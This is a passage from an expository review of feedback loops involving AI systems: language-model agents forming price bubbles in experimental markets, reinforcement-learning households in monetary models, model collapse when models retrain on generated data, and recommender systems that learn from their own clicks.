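Saxena and colleagues argue that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate an accelerating price but do not calculate the fundamental value. Some of their evidence is causal. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning and changed nothing else, the bubbles disappeared. But o3, a more capable model, produced a bubble in every market. It also identified the experiment from its instructions, so it may have been partly reproducing a result from its training data.

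GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the experiment too. Saxena and colleagues think this matters little, since no model could recall how high the human bubbles had gone and none reproduced the human results exactly. That makes simple imitation unlikely, but recognizing the experiment may still make it easier for a model to settle on 60 at once. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing it.

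The results did not depend much on the randomness and memory settings. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every market under eight of the nine combinations tested, and in three of five markets under the ninth. Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 under all nine, though most were tested in only one market. The newest of the 15 models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

### Mixed markets

Saxena and colleagues then put six models into one market. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, always formed bubbles on their own, and the other four (R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini) never did. The mixed market formed a bubble in 26 of 50 runs, which differed only in the randomness of the models' answers. In 15 of these 26 runs the turbulence came mostly in the first half, in 5 it lasted throughout, and in 6 it came after a fairly calm first half.

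The feedback slope suggests that this market should have been much calmer. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, only the other four forecasts would have responded to prices, giving a slope of 4/6 × 20/21, or 0.63. For swings to grow, those four would have had to extrapolate about 1.6 times each price change, compared with 1.05 times when all six follow the trend. The price also could not have passed 660, however high the other four forecast. In some runs it went well above that, so the two models must have stopped forecasting 60.

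A simpler market, with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one copy of Gemini-3-Flash, shows why. Gemini began by forecasting 60, which is rational only while the others forecast 60 too. Forecasters earn 1,300 points for an exact forecast and nothing if they miss by 7 or more, so a forecast of 60 earns nothing once the price passes 67. If the five Qwen copies kept forecasting 200 and Gemini forecast 60, the price would be 171 and Gemini would miss by 111. The only forecast Gemini could make that would prove exactly right is 192, because making it would raise the price to 192.

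Judging by its written justifications, Gemini-3-Flash seems to have worked out how the others were forecasting, predicted their next forecasts and based its own on them. GPT-5 Mini, in the same position, first mixed the fundamental value with the trend and only later switched to the trend entirely. Over 15 runs, Gemini-3-Flash earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies in its markets and 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Part of Gemini-3-Flash's advantage came from knowledge outside the experiment, because it sometimes cited the pricing rule, which the instructions do not contain.

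The two models had opposite effects on volatility.

| Sixth forecaster beside five Qwen3-14B copies | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half the height |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash increased its own earnings but made the market more volatile. The price rose only slightly faster with Gemini than with a sixth Qwen copy, so Gemini mainly sped up crashes. GPT-5 Mini slowed the rise by more than a third, probably because its forecasts stayed near the fundamental value for longer. The market was therefore less stable with Gemini than with GPT-5 Mini, even though Gemini forecast more accurately.

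### A trading market with few bubbles

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found much calmer prices. Their agents bought and sold an asset over 30 periods instead of only forecasting its price. The asset paid an average dividend of 0.7, cash earned 5 percent interest, and at the end the experimenters bought back every share at its fundamental value of 14. Each single-model market had 20 copies of one of six models, all older than most of the models Saxena and colleagues used.

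With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o as traders, the price was typically within about 1 of the fundamental value of 14. The largest deviations among the models were about 4 for Grok-2 and about 5 for GPT-3.5. The average price in 19 human markets was about 21 away from the fundamental value. Grok-2's markets had a recognisable bubble and crash, while GPT-3.5's price rose steadily and never crashed. In three mixed markets with four copies of each model, two stayed close to the fundamental value and one formed a bubble, though a smaller one than people usually produce.

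The difference in models cannot be the whole explanation, since some newer models form bubbles and some older ones do not. The two markets also reward different behavior. In the trading market, a trader who knows that a share is worth 14 can profit by selling it at 20. The 20 earns 1 in interest each period, while the share pays an average dividend of 0.7, and at the end the trader still has the 20, when the share is worth 14. Such sales also push the price down. In the forecasting market, a forecaster who knows that a share is worth 60 earns nothing from that knowledge while everyone else forecasts 200, and the best response to their forecasts pushes the price up.

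Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are a poor substitute for human traders. This fits their six models but not language models in general, because Qwen3-14B produced human-like bubbles.

### What the models learn and what stays fixed

Language models also extrapolate trends when their forecasts have no effect on prices. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, found that models forecast that recent returns on individual stocks will continue, although such returns tend to reverse, and that this tendency is hard to remove with better prompts. Gusella and Vicario (2025), in *Generative Agents and Expectations*, had a language model choose between following trends and relying on fundamental value, using data on the S&P 500 stock index from 1990 to 2020. The model's choices were consistent with economists' estimates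 for real investors over that period.

However, the model's training data may cover those decades, and tests on past data can overstate the skill of a forecaster trained on the outcomes. In *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT did about as well as standard methods when asked to forecast American inflation as if from an earlier date, but its forecasts of inflation that had not yet happened were largely inaccurate and out of date. Laboratory markets avoid most of this problem, because a model's training data may include the design of the market but cannot include its prices.

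In the laboratory markets, language models adapt to prices only through the prompt, and their weights never change. A copy of Qwen3-14B that has just forecast prices during a bubble and a crash starts the next market in the same state as it started the last one. These studies therefore test only one kind of feedback, in which forecasts move the price and the price enters the next prompt. They do not test what happens when a company trains its next model on prices that the last model caused.

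The result of such training is hard to predict because data from a growing bubble favour strong extrapolation, while data from after the crash count against it. Whether a retrained Qwen3-14B would follow trends more or less closely would depend on how much of each phase was in its training data, and no experiment here measured that. These studies came closest to retraining by accident, when descriptions of the 2008 experiment ended up in the training data of models that later forecast prices in a copy of it.

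### A household that learns by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters in response to data that its own actions produced. The learner tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2023, first released in 2021), Chen, Joseph and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train the only household in a model economy. The household starts with no knowledge of the economy and learns how much to work, spend and save, with its own utility as the reward. The central bank follows a rule that never sets the interest rate below zero, which gives the economy two steady states, one at the inflation target of 4 percent a year and the other a "liquidity trap" with inflation of about half a percent.

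The feedback slope b is 0.77 near the target and 1.34 in the liquidity trap. Output in this model does not depend on inflation, so if people expect inflation to be one point higher, the nominal interest rate has to rise by about a point (1.01) to keep the real rate unchanged. The bank raises the rate only when current inflation rises. Near the target it adds 1.31 points for each point of inflation, so inflation has to rise by 1.01/1.31 = 0.77 points. In the liquidity trap it adds only 0.76 points, so inflation has to rise by 1.34 points.

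Government debt grows by 1 percent a quarter if taxes are fixed and shrinks by 1 percent a quarter if taxes rise by 2 cents for each dollar of debt. Combining strong or weak monetary policy with fixed or responsive taxes gives four regimes. The last column shows how far inflation ended up from its steady state, as a percentage of the steady-state rate.

| Central bank | Taxes | Forecasters who average past data | Neural-network household | Remaining distance |
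|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | Rise with debt | Converge | Converges | 0.3% |
| Strong response | Fixed | Do not converge | Converges | 0.3% |
| Weak response | Rise with debt | Do not converge | Converges roughly | 9.2% |
| Weak response | Fixed | Converge | Converges roughly | 5.2% |

Forecasters who average past data learn the steady state in only two of the regimes. With strong monetary policy and fixed taxes, they fail because debt explodes. With weak policy and responsive taxes, the slope of 1.34 pushes their forecasts away from the steady state. In the last row they succeed despite that slope, because inflation there depends on both expectations and the debt it has to erode.

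The neural-network household came close to the steady state in all four regimes. Weak monetary policy made learning slower and less precise. Inflation was off by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per quarter, but the household's money holdings were off by 7 to 12 percent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the household's goal. A forecaster who fits past data follows the local dynamics around the steady state. The household instead tries an action and keeps the change if its utility goes up, so it can move towards a steady state from which a least-squares forecaster would drift away.

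The design also made the task easier in ways that real households could not copy. The household trained for 2.5 million quarterly steps, or 625,000 years, and training repeatedly restarted from random points in a region around the steady state under test. Like the wider training data that Schaab and Scheidegger used to make their neural networks reach a solution, these restarts expose the network to situations that its own behaviour would rarely produce.

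The household is also the only one in its economy, so its spending directly sets inflation, and its reward includes the effects. In a country with millions of households, no single household could discover by experiment how their joint spending affects prices. The result shows that a learner with enough restarts and enough influence can find equilibria that are not E-stable, but it does not show that a population of such learners would find them.

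### Later learners and their limits

Flexible forecasters such as neural networks are still subject to a form of the E-stability condition. In *Neural Network Learning for Nonlinear Economies*, Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison (2024) let people forecast with a neural network instead of a straight line and derive conditions under which they learn a rational expectations equilibrium, which they describe as an extension of E-stability to nonlinear models. In their examples, the central bank aims for a range of inflation rates instead of a single one, and people may be able to learn only some of the economy's equilibria if shocks last long or the economy has inertia. These forecasters fit data, as least-squares forecasters do, which suggests that Chen and colleagues' household succeeded more because it learned from rewards, or because of the restarts, than because it used a neural network.

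Most later work uses reinforcement learning to compute equilibria in economies with many households. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues in which households see prices but not the distribution of wealth. Training adjusts each household's behaviour while holding prices fixed, then recalculates the prices. The method therefore searches for the counterpart of a performatively stable model, since each adjustment ignores the effect of the household's behaviour on prices. It solved a standard model with unequal households in 55 seconds on one graphics processor, and its results matched those under rational expectations. Letting the households remember a few past prices changed little.

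Other economists have modelled whole economies in which each agent learns separately. Gabriele and colleagues (2026) trained up to 529 households at once and reproduced the results of standard models. Curry and colleagues (2022) modelled an economy with 100 workers, 10 firms and a government. When all these agents learned at the same time from the start, they did not find any sensible behaviour, and the researchers had to train the groups in stages. A version with foreign trade ended up in several quite different equilibria. According to the survey, guarantees that such methods converge exist only for small problems in which the learner can keep a table of every situation and action.

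Kaplowitz (2025), also in the survey, tested whether a household that started at the rational solution would stay there. The household did not know its risk of unemployment and kept updating a neural network for 50 quarters. Its errors came to depend on its own history, and households that had been unemployed later spent less than others in the same position, as real households do. Here learning moved the household away from the equilibrium, at least over those 50 quarters, and made the model more realistic.

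In financial markets, learners influence their data more directly. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, used deep reinforcement learning to train investors in a simulated market where their trades move the price. The investors behaved broadly like a rational trader who knows how the market works, but in some conditions they fell well short of that benchmark.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, compared Q-learning with language models in a game where investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. As in a bank run, the best choice for each investor depends on what the others do. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but when there was a risk of default they withdrew too much and made the fund more fragile.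 The language models correctly identified the structure of the game, but their predictions of what the others would do differed, which made the outcome harder to predict.

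## Experiments on models trained on AI-generated data

In the laboratory markets, language models reacted to prices they had helped set but were never trained on them. Researchers who study model collapse do retrain their models, and call each round a generation.

### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

The simplest version of these experiments uses a normal distribution instead of a neural network. Each generation fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's distribution, starting from one with a variance of 1. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which is closer to the sample than the true mean is, so the fitted variance is on average 1 percent smaller than the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. The expected variance therefore falls by 1 percent a generation, to 37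 percent of its original value after 100 generations. The median is lower, at about 13 percent, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, but the normal distribution still loses variance in a typical run. Although the expected variance stays at 1, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a fall of 10 percent followed by a rise of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original. The median run has 36 percent of its starting variance after 100 generations and less than 0.01 percent after 1,000. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) proposes a similar correction for neural networks and reports that it slows the loss of variety.

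With no real data, the feedback slope b is exactly 1, the borderline case that the E-stability theorem excludes. Nothing corrects sampling errors, so they accumulate.

If 10 of the 100 numbers in each generation instead come from the true distribution, b is 0.9 and the expected variance settles at 95 percent of the true variance. The fitted mean ends up about as accurate as an estimate from 20 real numbers. The 90 generated numbers add about as much information as 10 more real ones would, because they carry some information from earlier generations' real data.

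### The first experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its variance goes to zero with probability one, for any fixed sample size and even with an unbiased variance estimate. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which little of the original variety is left. Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. If a fact makes up one in a million of the data and each training set has a million items, there is a 37 percent chance that the next set does not contain it, and without real data it can never come back.

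The researchers' main experiment used OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had a model generate the next 64 tokens for each block, and trained the next model on the results. They measured perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, the damage was minor. In one example, a ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

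The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of keeping real text, because the models that kept some also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, and so removes unusual text by design. Their experiment therefore combines sampling error with a strong bias toward typical text.

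Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, separated these two causes in image generators. They trained each generation of models from scratch on faces or handwritten digits and varied how strongly the generator favoured typical images. Without this preference, both realism and variety declined, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. When the generator favoured typical images, the digits stayed legible but converged towards a single version of each numeral.

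Suppose each generation draws its samples from a normal distribution with 80 percent of the fitted variance, which is how Alemohammad and colleagues represent the preference for typical outputs. After ten generations, 11 percent of the original variance remains, compared with 90 percent under sampling error alone in the example with 100 draws.

They also compared two ways of adding real data. Keeping the same real images in every training set slowed the decline but did not stop it within the few generations they ran. When they added new real images each time, quality settled at a level that did not depend on the first model. In that case moderate amounts of generated data could help, as in the example with 10 real numbers, though the useful amount shrank when the generator favoured typical outputs.

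### Missing tails and wasted data

Developers count on error falling steadily as they add training data, a pattern called a scaling law. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyses how AI-generated data change this pattern. In the paper's simplest model, learning means memorising facts, and the fact of rank i appears with probability proportional to i^−β.

If β = 1.5 and the generator knows only the 1,000 most common facts, about 2.4 percent of real questions concern rarer facts, so a model trained only on the generator's output can't get its error below 2.4 percent. More data stops helping at around 1,000^1.5, or 32,000 examples. If 2 percent of the examples are real, the error stays near 2.4 percent until there are around 1.6 million examples, then falls about as fast as it would if the model had trained on the real examples alone.

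Dohmatob and colleagues prove that adding real data about rare facts helps only if the data begin almost exactly where the generator's coverage ends. For example, if the generator covers facts up to rank 1,000 and the real data begin at rank 2,000, the gap between them keeps the error from falling further.

One experiment tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model received the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the last 32, and the next generation trained on this generated text. The first set of generated text was of limited use for training, and the second set was much less useful. Mixing in 2 percent of the original text considerably reduced the damage. A second experiment trained a small network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Networks trained only on an earlier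 network's answers failed to learn some divisors that the same kind of network learned from correct data.

The generator in the Llama2 experiment also deliberately excluded the least likely words at every step, those that together made up the last 10 percent of probability. Deployed models often do the same because it makes text read better, so the experiment is realistic, but it does not show what would happen if the generator sampled from its full distribution.

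### Errors that each model adds

Sampling error is random in direction, but a model can also make the same mistake every time. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this in *Data Feedback Loops*, before the term "model collapse" existed. Suppose photographs of women in hospitals show nurses two thirds of the time and doctors one third, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model is most accurate if it labels everyone a nurse. If half of all new labels online come from that model, the share of nurse labels in the training data rises from 67 percent to 83 percent. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses keeps the share at 67 percent, but its accuracy is 56 percent instead of 67.

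Taori and Hashimoto let people add m examples and the model add k examples to a growing pool in each round. If training never makes a model more biased than its data by more than δ, the total amplification is at most

δ × (m + k)/m

If each round adds m human-made examples and k model-made ones, a share b = k/(m + k) of the new data comes from the model. When each training run adds a bias of at most δ, a bias of x in one model becomes, in the long run, at most δ + bx in the next. The bias is therefore limited by the fixed point of this line, δ/(1 − b). With nine model-made examples for each human-made one, a bias of one percentage point per training run can grow to at most ten points.

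Their experiments fit this account. An image classifier with unevenly distributed labels remained stable. A system that labels who is doing what in a photograph started with a large δ and amplified gender bias. Language models became more toxic and repetitive, much more with beam search than with random sampling. Deliberately overfitting the language model made beam search considerably more stable, because models that memorise their training data tend to reproduce its proportions.

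Alemohammad and colleagues saw the same accumulation in images. Their face generator left a faint cross-hatched pattern on its images, and with no real data in the training set to dilute it, the pattern became stronger with each generation of the model.

### Keeping the old data

The alarming results came mainly from experiments in which each model's outputs replaced the earlier data. Bertrand and colleagues gave one of the first replies. According to a summary by Dohmatob and colleagues, Bertrand's group proved that repeated retraining can remain stable if the share of real data is high enough and some technical conditions hold, but is likely to degenerate without any real data.

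In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that replacing old training data is unrealistic because developers add new data to it instead. They cited Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion.

They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on a collection of children's stories. Each new model trained either on the previous model's stories alone or on the original stories plus those of every earlier model. Error on held-out stories rose with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation, for every model size and sampling method they tried. A larger training set was not the main reason. When they replaced the data but generated as much text as the accumulated pool would have contained, the models still got worse, only more slowly. (The "real" stories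 came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment measures drift from the first data set rather than from human writing.)

A theorem about linear regression shows why keeping earlier data helps. Each generation adds sampling noise, but if batch i makes up 1/i of the pool when it is added, its noise is weighted by 1/i² in the squared error. The total error from this noise is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, the same sum that limits the noise in Bray's market. This sum never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many generations are added.

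The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The last row comes from applying the same reasoning to a constant supply of new real data.

| Training data for each new model | 5th model | 100th model | 1,000th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the last model | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A growing number of batches, all from the last model | 2.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Original data and all earlier outputs | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
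| One batch, a tenth of it new real data | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Accumulation stops the error from growing but does not remove it, because b is still 1 if a model generates all the new data. In the normal distribution example, the expected variance would settle at 98.4 percent of its original value instead of falling to zero.

Some experiments don't fit the theorem. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on accumulated data, the error kept rising, though far more slowly than when they replaced the old data each time, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. They also cite an earlier study by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which a different generator deteriorated quickly even though it was trained on real faces along with a growing pool of generated ones.

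Systematic error may explain these exceptions. The theorem assumes that each model fits its data without bias. If each model instead adds a bias of δ, and all new data are generated, the pool's bias rises by δ/2 in the second generation, δ/3 in the third, and so on. These increases shrink, but their sum grows without limit. The hundredth model's bias would be 5.2δ and the thousandth's 7.5δ. Such slow growth is hard to distinguish from an error that is about to level off in experiments that last fewer than ten generations.

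### How quickly new human data correct an error

Hardt studies the same loop but asks how quickly human data pull a model back. The analysis concerns the probabilities a language model gives to the next word in each context, with human text as the stable signal. It assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so each new model exactly reproduces the word frequencies in its training set.

Suppose each model trains only on the latest batch, and a fixed share b of that batch comes from the previous model. Each round then multiplies the model's distance from human text by b. If b is 90 percent, the distance shrinks to a tenth in 22 rounds.

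The error still disappears if the human share declines over time, for example as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, provided the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the original error remains permanently.

Pooling all past data makes correction much slower. If each round adds r units of human text and g units from the current model to the pool, Hardt proves that the error shrinks like

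t^−(r/(r + g))

This is the rate at which least-squares forecasters learn. The share of each round's new data that copies the current model is g/(r + g), which corresponds to the economists' b. Then 1 − b = r/(r + g), and Hardt's formula becomes their t^−(1 − b). E-stability holds whenever r is above zero, but convergence can be slow. With r = 1 and g = 9, b is 0.9 and the exponent is only 0.1, so a tenfold improvement takes 10^10 times as many rounds.

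If the first pool contains only human text, the first model in this idealised setting has no error to correct, and adding its outputs changes nothing. The slow rate matters when the first pool contains errors or when the world changes. Suppose a country gets a new prime minister. Without generated text, the pool has to double before the share of outdated answers halves. With nine generated units for every human one, it has to grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, because the current model keeps adding mostly outdated answers.

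Developers, like economic forecasters, therefore have to choose the gain, which is how much weight new data gets. They can also give extra weight to recent or trusted sources, which Hardt's accumulation result does not cover.

### Rare facts and selected outputs

Even a constant supply of human text does not protect rare facts as well as Hardt's result suggests, because real training sets are finite. Suppose a fact appears once in a million items of human text, and each training set of a million items is 10 percent human and 90 percent generated. Once the fact drops out of a set, it can return only through the next set's 100,000 human items, which contain it about one time in ten. In the long run, it is missing from about 67 percent of the training sets, compared with 37 percent if all the data were human. Its average frequency is still exactly right, because the other sets contain it too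 often.

People also choose which outputs to keep, and their choices can change the fixed point that retraining converges to. Suppose half of all human pictures have warm colours, and people post a generated picture with warm colours twice as often as one with cool colours. If the training data contains no human pictures, the odds of warm colours double each generation, and after ten generations 99.9 percent of the pictures are warm. If a tenth of each training set consists of human pictures, the share settles at 91 percent. The human pictures prevent complete collapse, but retraining still converges smoothly to a share of warm pictures far above the half found in human pictures.

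The preference for typical outputs works the same way. If each model draws samples with 80 percent of the fitted variance and a tenth of the data comes from humans, the variance settles at 36 percent of the human level. The feedback slope for the variance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, lower than the 0.9 without selection, so the loop converges faster, but to a lower variance.

Selection can also improve a model if it brings in outside information. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers to mathematics problems are correct, and a checking program keeps all the correct answers and one in five of the wrong ones. Then 88 percent of the answers in the next training set are correct. If the model trained on that set also answers 88 percent of problems correctly, the same filter produces a set that is 97 percent correct. The improvement requires no new human-written answers because the checker supplies information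 that the model lacks. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work that reaches a similar conclusion, that training on generated data at scale requires verification.

A checker preserves only the properties it tests, so it would not help preserve different ways of solving the same problem. For most writing, no program can distinguish a good text from a bad one.

### What is still in dispute

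Recent reviews still disagree about whether real data can prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) argues that real data, old or new, bring only "temporary relief". *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) is more moderate, saying that loops with enough human data avoid collapse.

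Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, Dohmatob and colleagues include a loss of scaling, and others include any lasting decline. In the straight-line example, a small share of generated data causes a small but lasting error if the model has a systematic bias. When the generated share b is 0.1, the final bias is 1.11δ. It would be misleading to use the same word for that error and for text that degenerates into lists of jackrabbits.

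The claim that relief is temporary is harder to defend for new human data. Alemohammad and colleagues found a stable level in that case, and Hardt's theorem and Taori and Hashimoto's bound support the same conclusion. The claim is stronger for a fixed stock of old data, which cannot supply new facts and has not stopped image generators from deteriorating. *When AI Eats Itself* also makes the practical point that good human data are scarce and developers may struggle to keep the right balance.

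Two experiments from 2026 try to separate causes that earlier ones mixed together. *SIGMA* (2026) varies the share of human-written text while keeping the total amount of training text constant. To separate the effect of the data from that of repeated training, it also compares two procedures: restarting from the same base model in every generation, and continuing from the previous generation's model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests whether training on generated biographies strengthens social biases. It includes a control model trained repeatedly on human biographies alone, so that the effects of repeated training are not mistaken for those of generated text.

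None of the experiments described here closely resembles how companies build their largest models. The biggest model tested had seven billion parameters, and Dohmatob and colleagues only fine-tuned it. Companies also filter their data, mix outputs from many models and pay people to write new examples.

The most important unknown is how much of the text in real training data is AI-generated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for much of their training text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. The overall share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points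 a year in the previous two years.

If b were 0.24, a systematic bias would grow by a factor of about 1.3, and at 0.33 by about 1.5. Both values of b are well below the values near 1 that cause trouble in the experiments. But these percentages are only a rough guide to b. They count human articles polished by AI the same as articles written entirely by AI, which overstates the feedback. They also leave out the text that companies generate privately for training, which could make b much higher.

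Filtering could move b in either direction. AI text appeared on only 12 percent of pages from the web's most linked-to sites, compared with 28 percent for the least linked-to, so a developer who favours well-known sites would collect less of it. Removing AI text page by page is harder. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the collapse experiments it reviews provide no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. Visokay and colleagues had to correct for substantial errors even in the detectors they chose. One of these detected only about 36 percent of the AI text in a multilingual test, so the study's figures for languages other than English are especially uncertain.

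The archive's overall AI share is also a poor guide to what a company adds in its next round, which determines b when data accumulate. Old human pages can keep the archive's average low for years after AI starts producing most new pages. Visokay and colleagues cite a survey of newly published English articles by the firm Graphite, in which the AI share rose sharply at first and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026.

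## Simulations of recommendation systems that learn from their own clicks

A language model trained on its own output loses rare facts because they drop out of its training data. Similarly, a recommendation system can fail to recommend good videos because it collects clicks only on the videos it shows.

In each round, the model ranks the items, users choose mostly from the top of the page, and the platform retrains the model on their choices. The platform records neither a choice nor a refusal for an item it did not show.

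*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system first shows both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. The system infers that they like dramas, shows them more, and gets more high ratings. It ends up treating the two viewers as identical because it never collects the ratings that would reveal their different tastes.

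### Three changes that look alike in a click log

Suppose the science-fiction fan clicks on science fiction less often than a year ago. The platform may have stopped showing it, which is exposure bias. The fan may have lost interest after a year of dramas, which is a change in taste. Or studios may have stopped making science fiction because dramas found bigger audiences, which is a change in supply.

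The platform could tell whether exposure, tastes or supply has changed by showing the fan a random selection of films. If only exposure has changed, the fan clicks on the science fiction. If tastes have changed, the fan ignores it, and if supply has changed, the selection contains little of it. Only exposure bias makes the model wrong about the user. In the other two cases, the model may be accurate, even though the feedback loop has changed the user's tastes or the films available.

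### Rankings that no data contradict

Suppose a page has room for one video, and 10 percent of people who see video A click on it, compared with 12 percent for video B. Early on, the platform showed B 50 times and got only 4 clicks, so it estimates B's click rate at 8 percent and shows everyone A. New data keep the estimate for A near 10 percent, but the estimate for B stays at 8 percent because nobody sees B.

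Any other estimate for B below 10 percent would also have persisted, so the platform has many self-confirming sets of forecasts, and the worse video ranks first in all of them. For a video on the page, the T-map returns its true click rate whatever the forecast was, so b is 0. For a video off the page, the platform has only the old estimate, so T(θ) = θ and b is 1. This is the same borderline case as a language model with no human data, where nothing corrects an error.

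A little random exposure removes the problem. Suppose the platform has 100,000 page views a month and fills 1 percent of them with a video picked at random. B then gets 500 views and about 60 clicks, which raises its estimate to 64/550, or 11.6 percent. Because clicks vary by chance, B overtakes A after one month about nine times in ten. After that, the platform loses about 10 clicks a month to the random views, compared with the 2,000 it was losing to the wrong ranking.

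Random exposure works much less well in a large catalogue. With 10,000 videos, the same 1,000 random views a month show each video about once every ten months, and giving each video 500 views would take more than 400 years. If the average video has a click rate of 2 percent, the platform also loses about 100 clicks a month by using these views for random videos. Platforms can do better with bandit algorithms, which give extra views to items whose estimates are still uncertain, and with models that estimate an unseen item's appeal from similar items.

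### What sets the feedback slope

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) compared eight recommendation algorithms by simulating two years of monthly retraining. The simulations started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the user picks from a set of generally popular items (40 percent), items from the user's own history (40 percent) and random unfamiliar items (20 percent).

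A simplified version with two equally good items fits the T-map. Let θ be one item's share of past purchases. If the recommender passes that share on unchanged and unaided users split evenly, then

T(θ) = (1 − adoption rate) × 0.5 + adoption rate × θ

so b is the adoption rate. But unaided users also follow popularity, and a recommender may exaggerate it. In general, near an even split,

b = adoption rate × g + (1 − adoption rate) × c

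where g is how far the recommended share moves when the past share moves by one, and c is the same for unaided choices. Suppose c is 0.4 and the recommender raises the odds to the power 1.5, turning a lead of 2 to 1 into one of 2.8 to 1. This makes g equal to 1.5.

| Adoption rate | b | Long-run split, if one item starts slightly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 50–50 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 50–50, reached slowly |
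| 0.8 | 1.28 | 91–9 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 100–0 |

Here the slope exceeds 1 when the adoption rate is above about 55 percent. The even split is then no longer E-stable, and an accidental lead becomes permanent.

The full simulation shows such concentration on Amazon. Barlacchi and colleagues measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when one item accounts for all sales. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. With SpectralCF and two other algorithms, the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled. Before the loop began, these three already recommended only 2 to 7 percent of the catalogue, while the other five recommended 39 to 71 percent. Their narrow selection may therefore explain much of the concentration, even without retraining. On Last.fm,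 the overlap between users grew by at most about 15 percent, and with one algorithm it shrank slightly.

The results for individuals are harder to interpret. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that the loop makes each person's purchases more diverse. The 2026 version calls such gains "illusory" because individual diversity falls month after month at any fixed adoption rate.

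Diversity falls even when the adoption rate is zero, meaning that nobody follows the recommender, so the recommender does not cause all of the decline. The simulated users narrow their own choices because most of the items they consider unaided are popular ones or old favourites. The recommender's effect is the difference between users who follow it and users who do not, measured at the same date. On Last.fm, users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly after two years. With SpectralCF, they did this mostly by dividing their time more evenly among artists they already knew.

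### The older evidence that retraining matters

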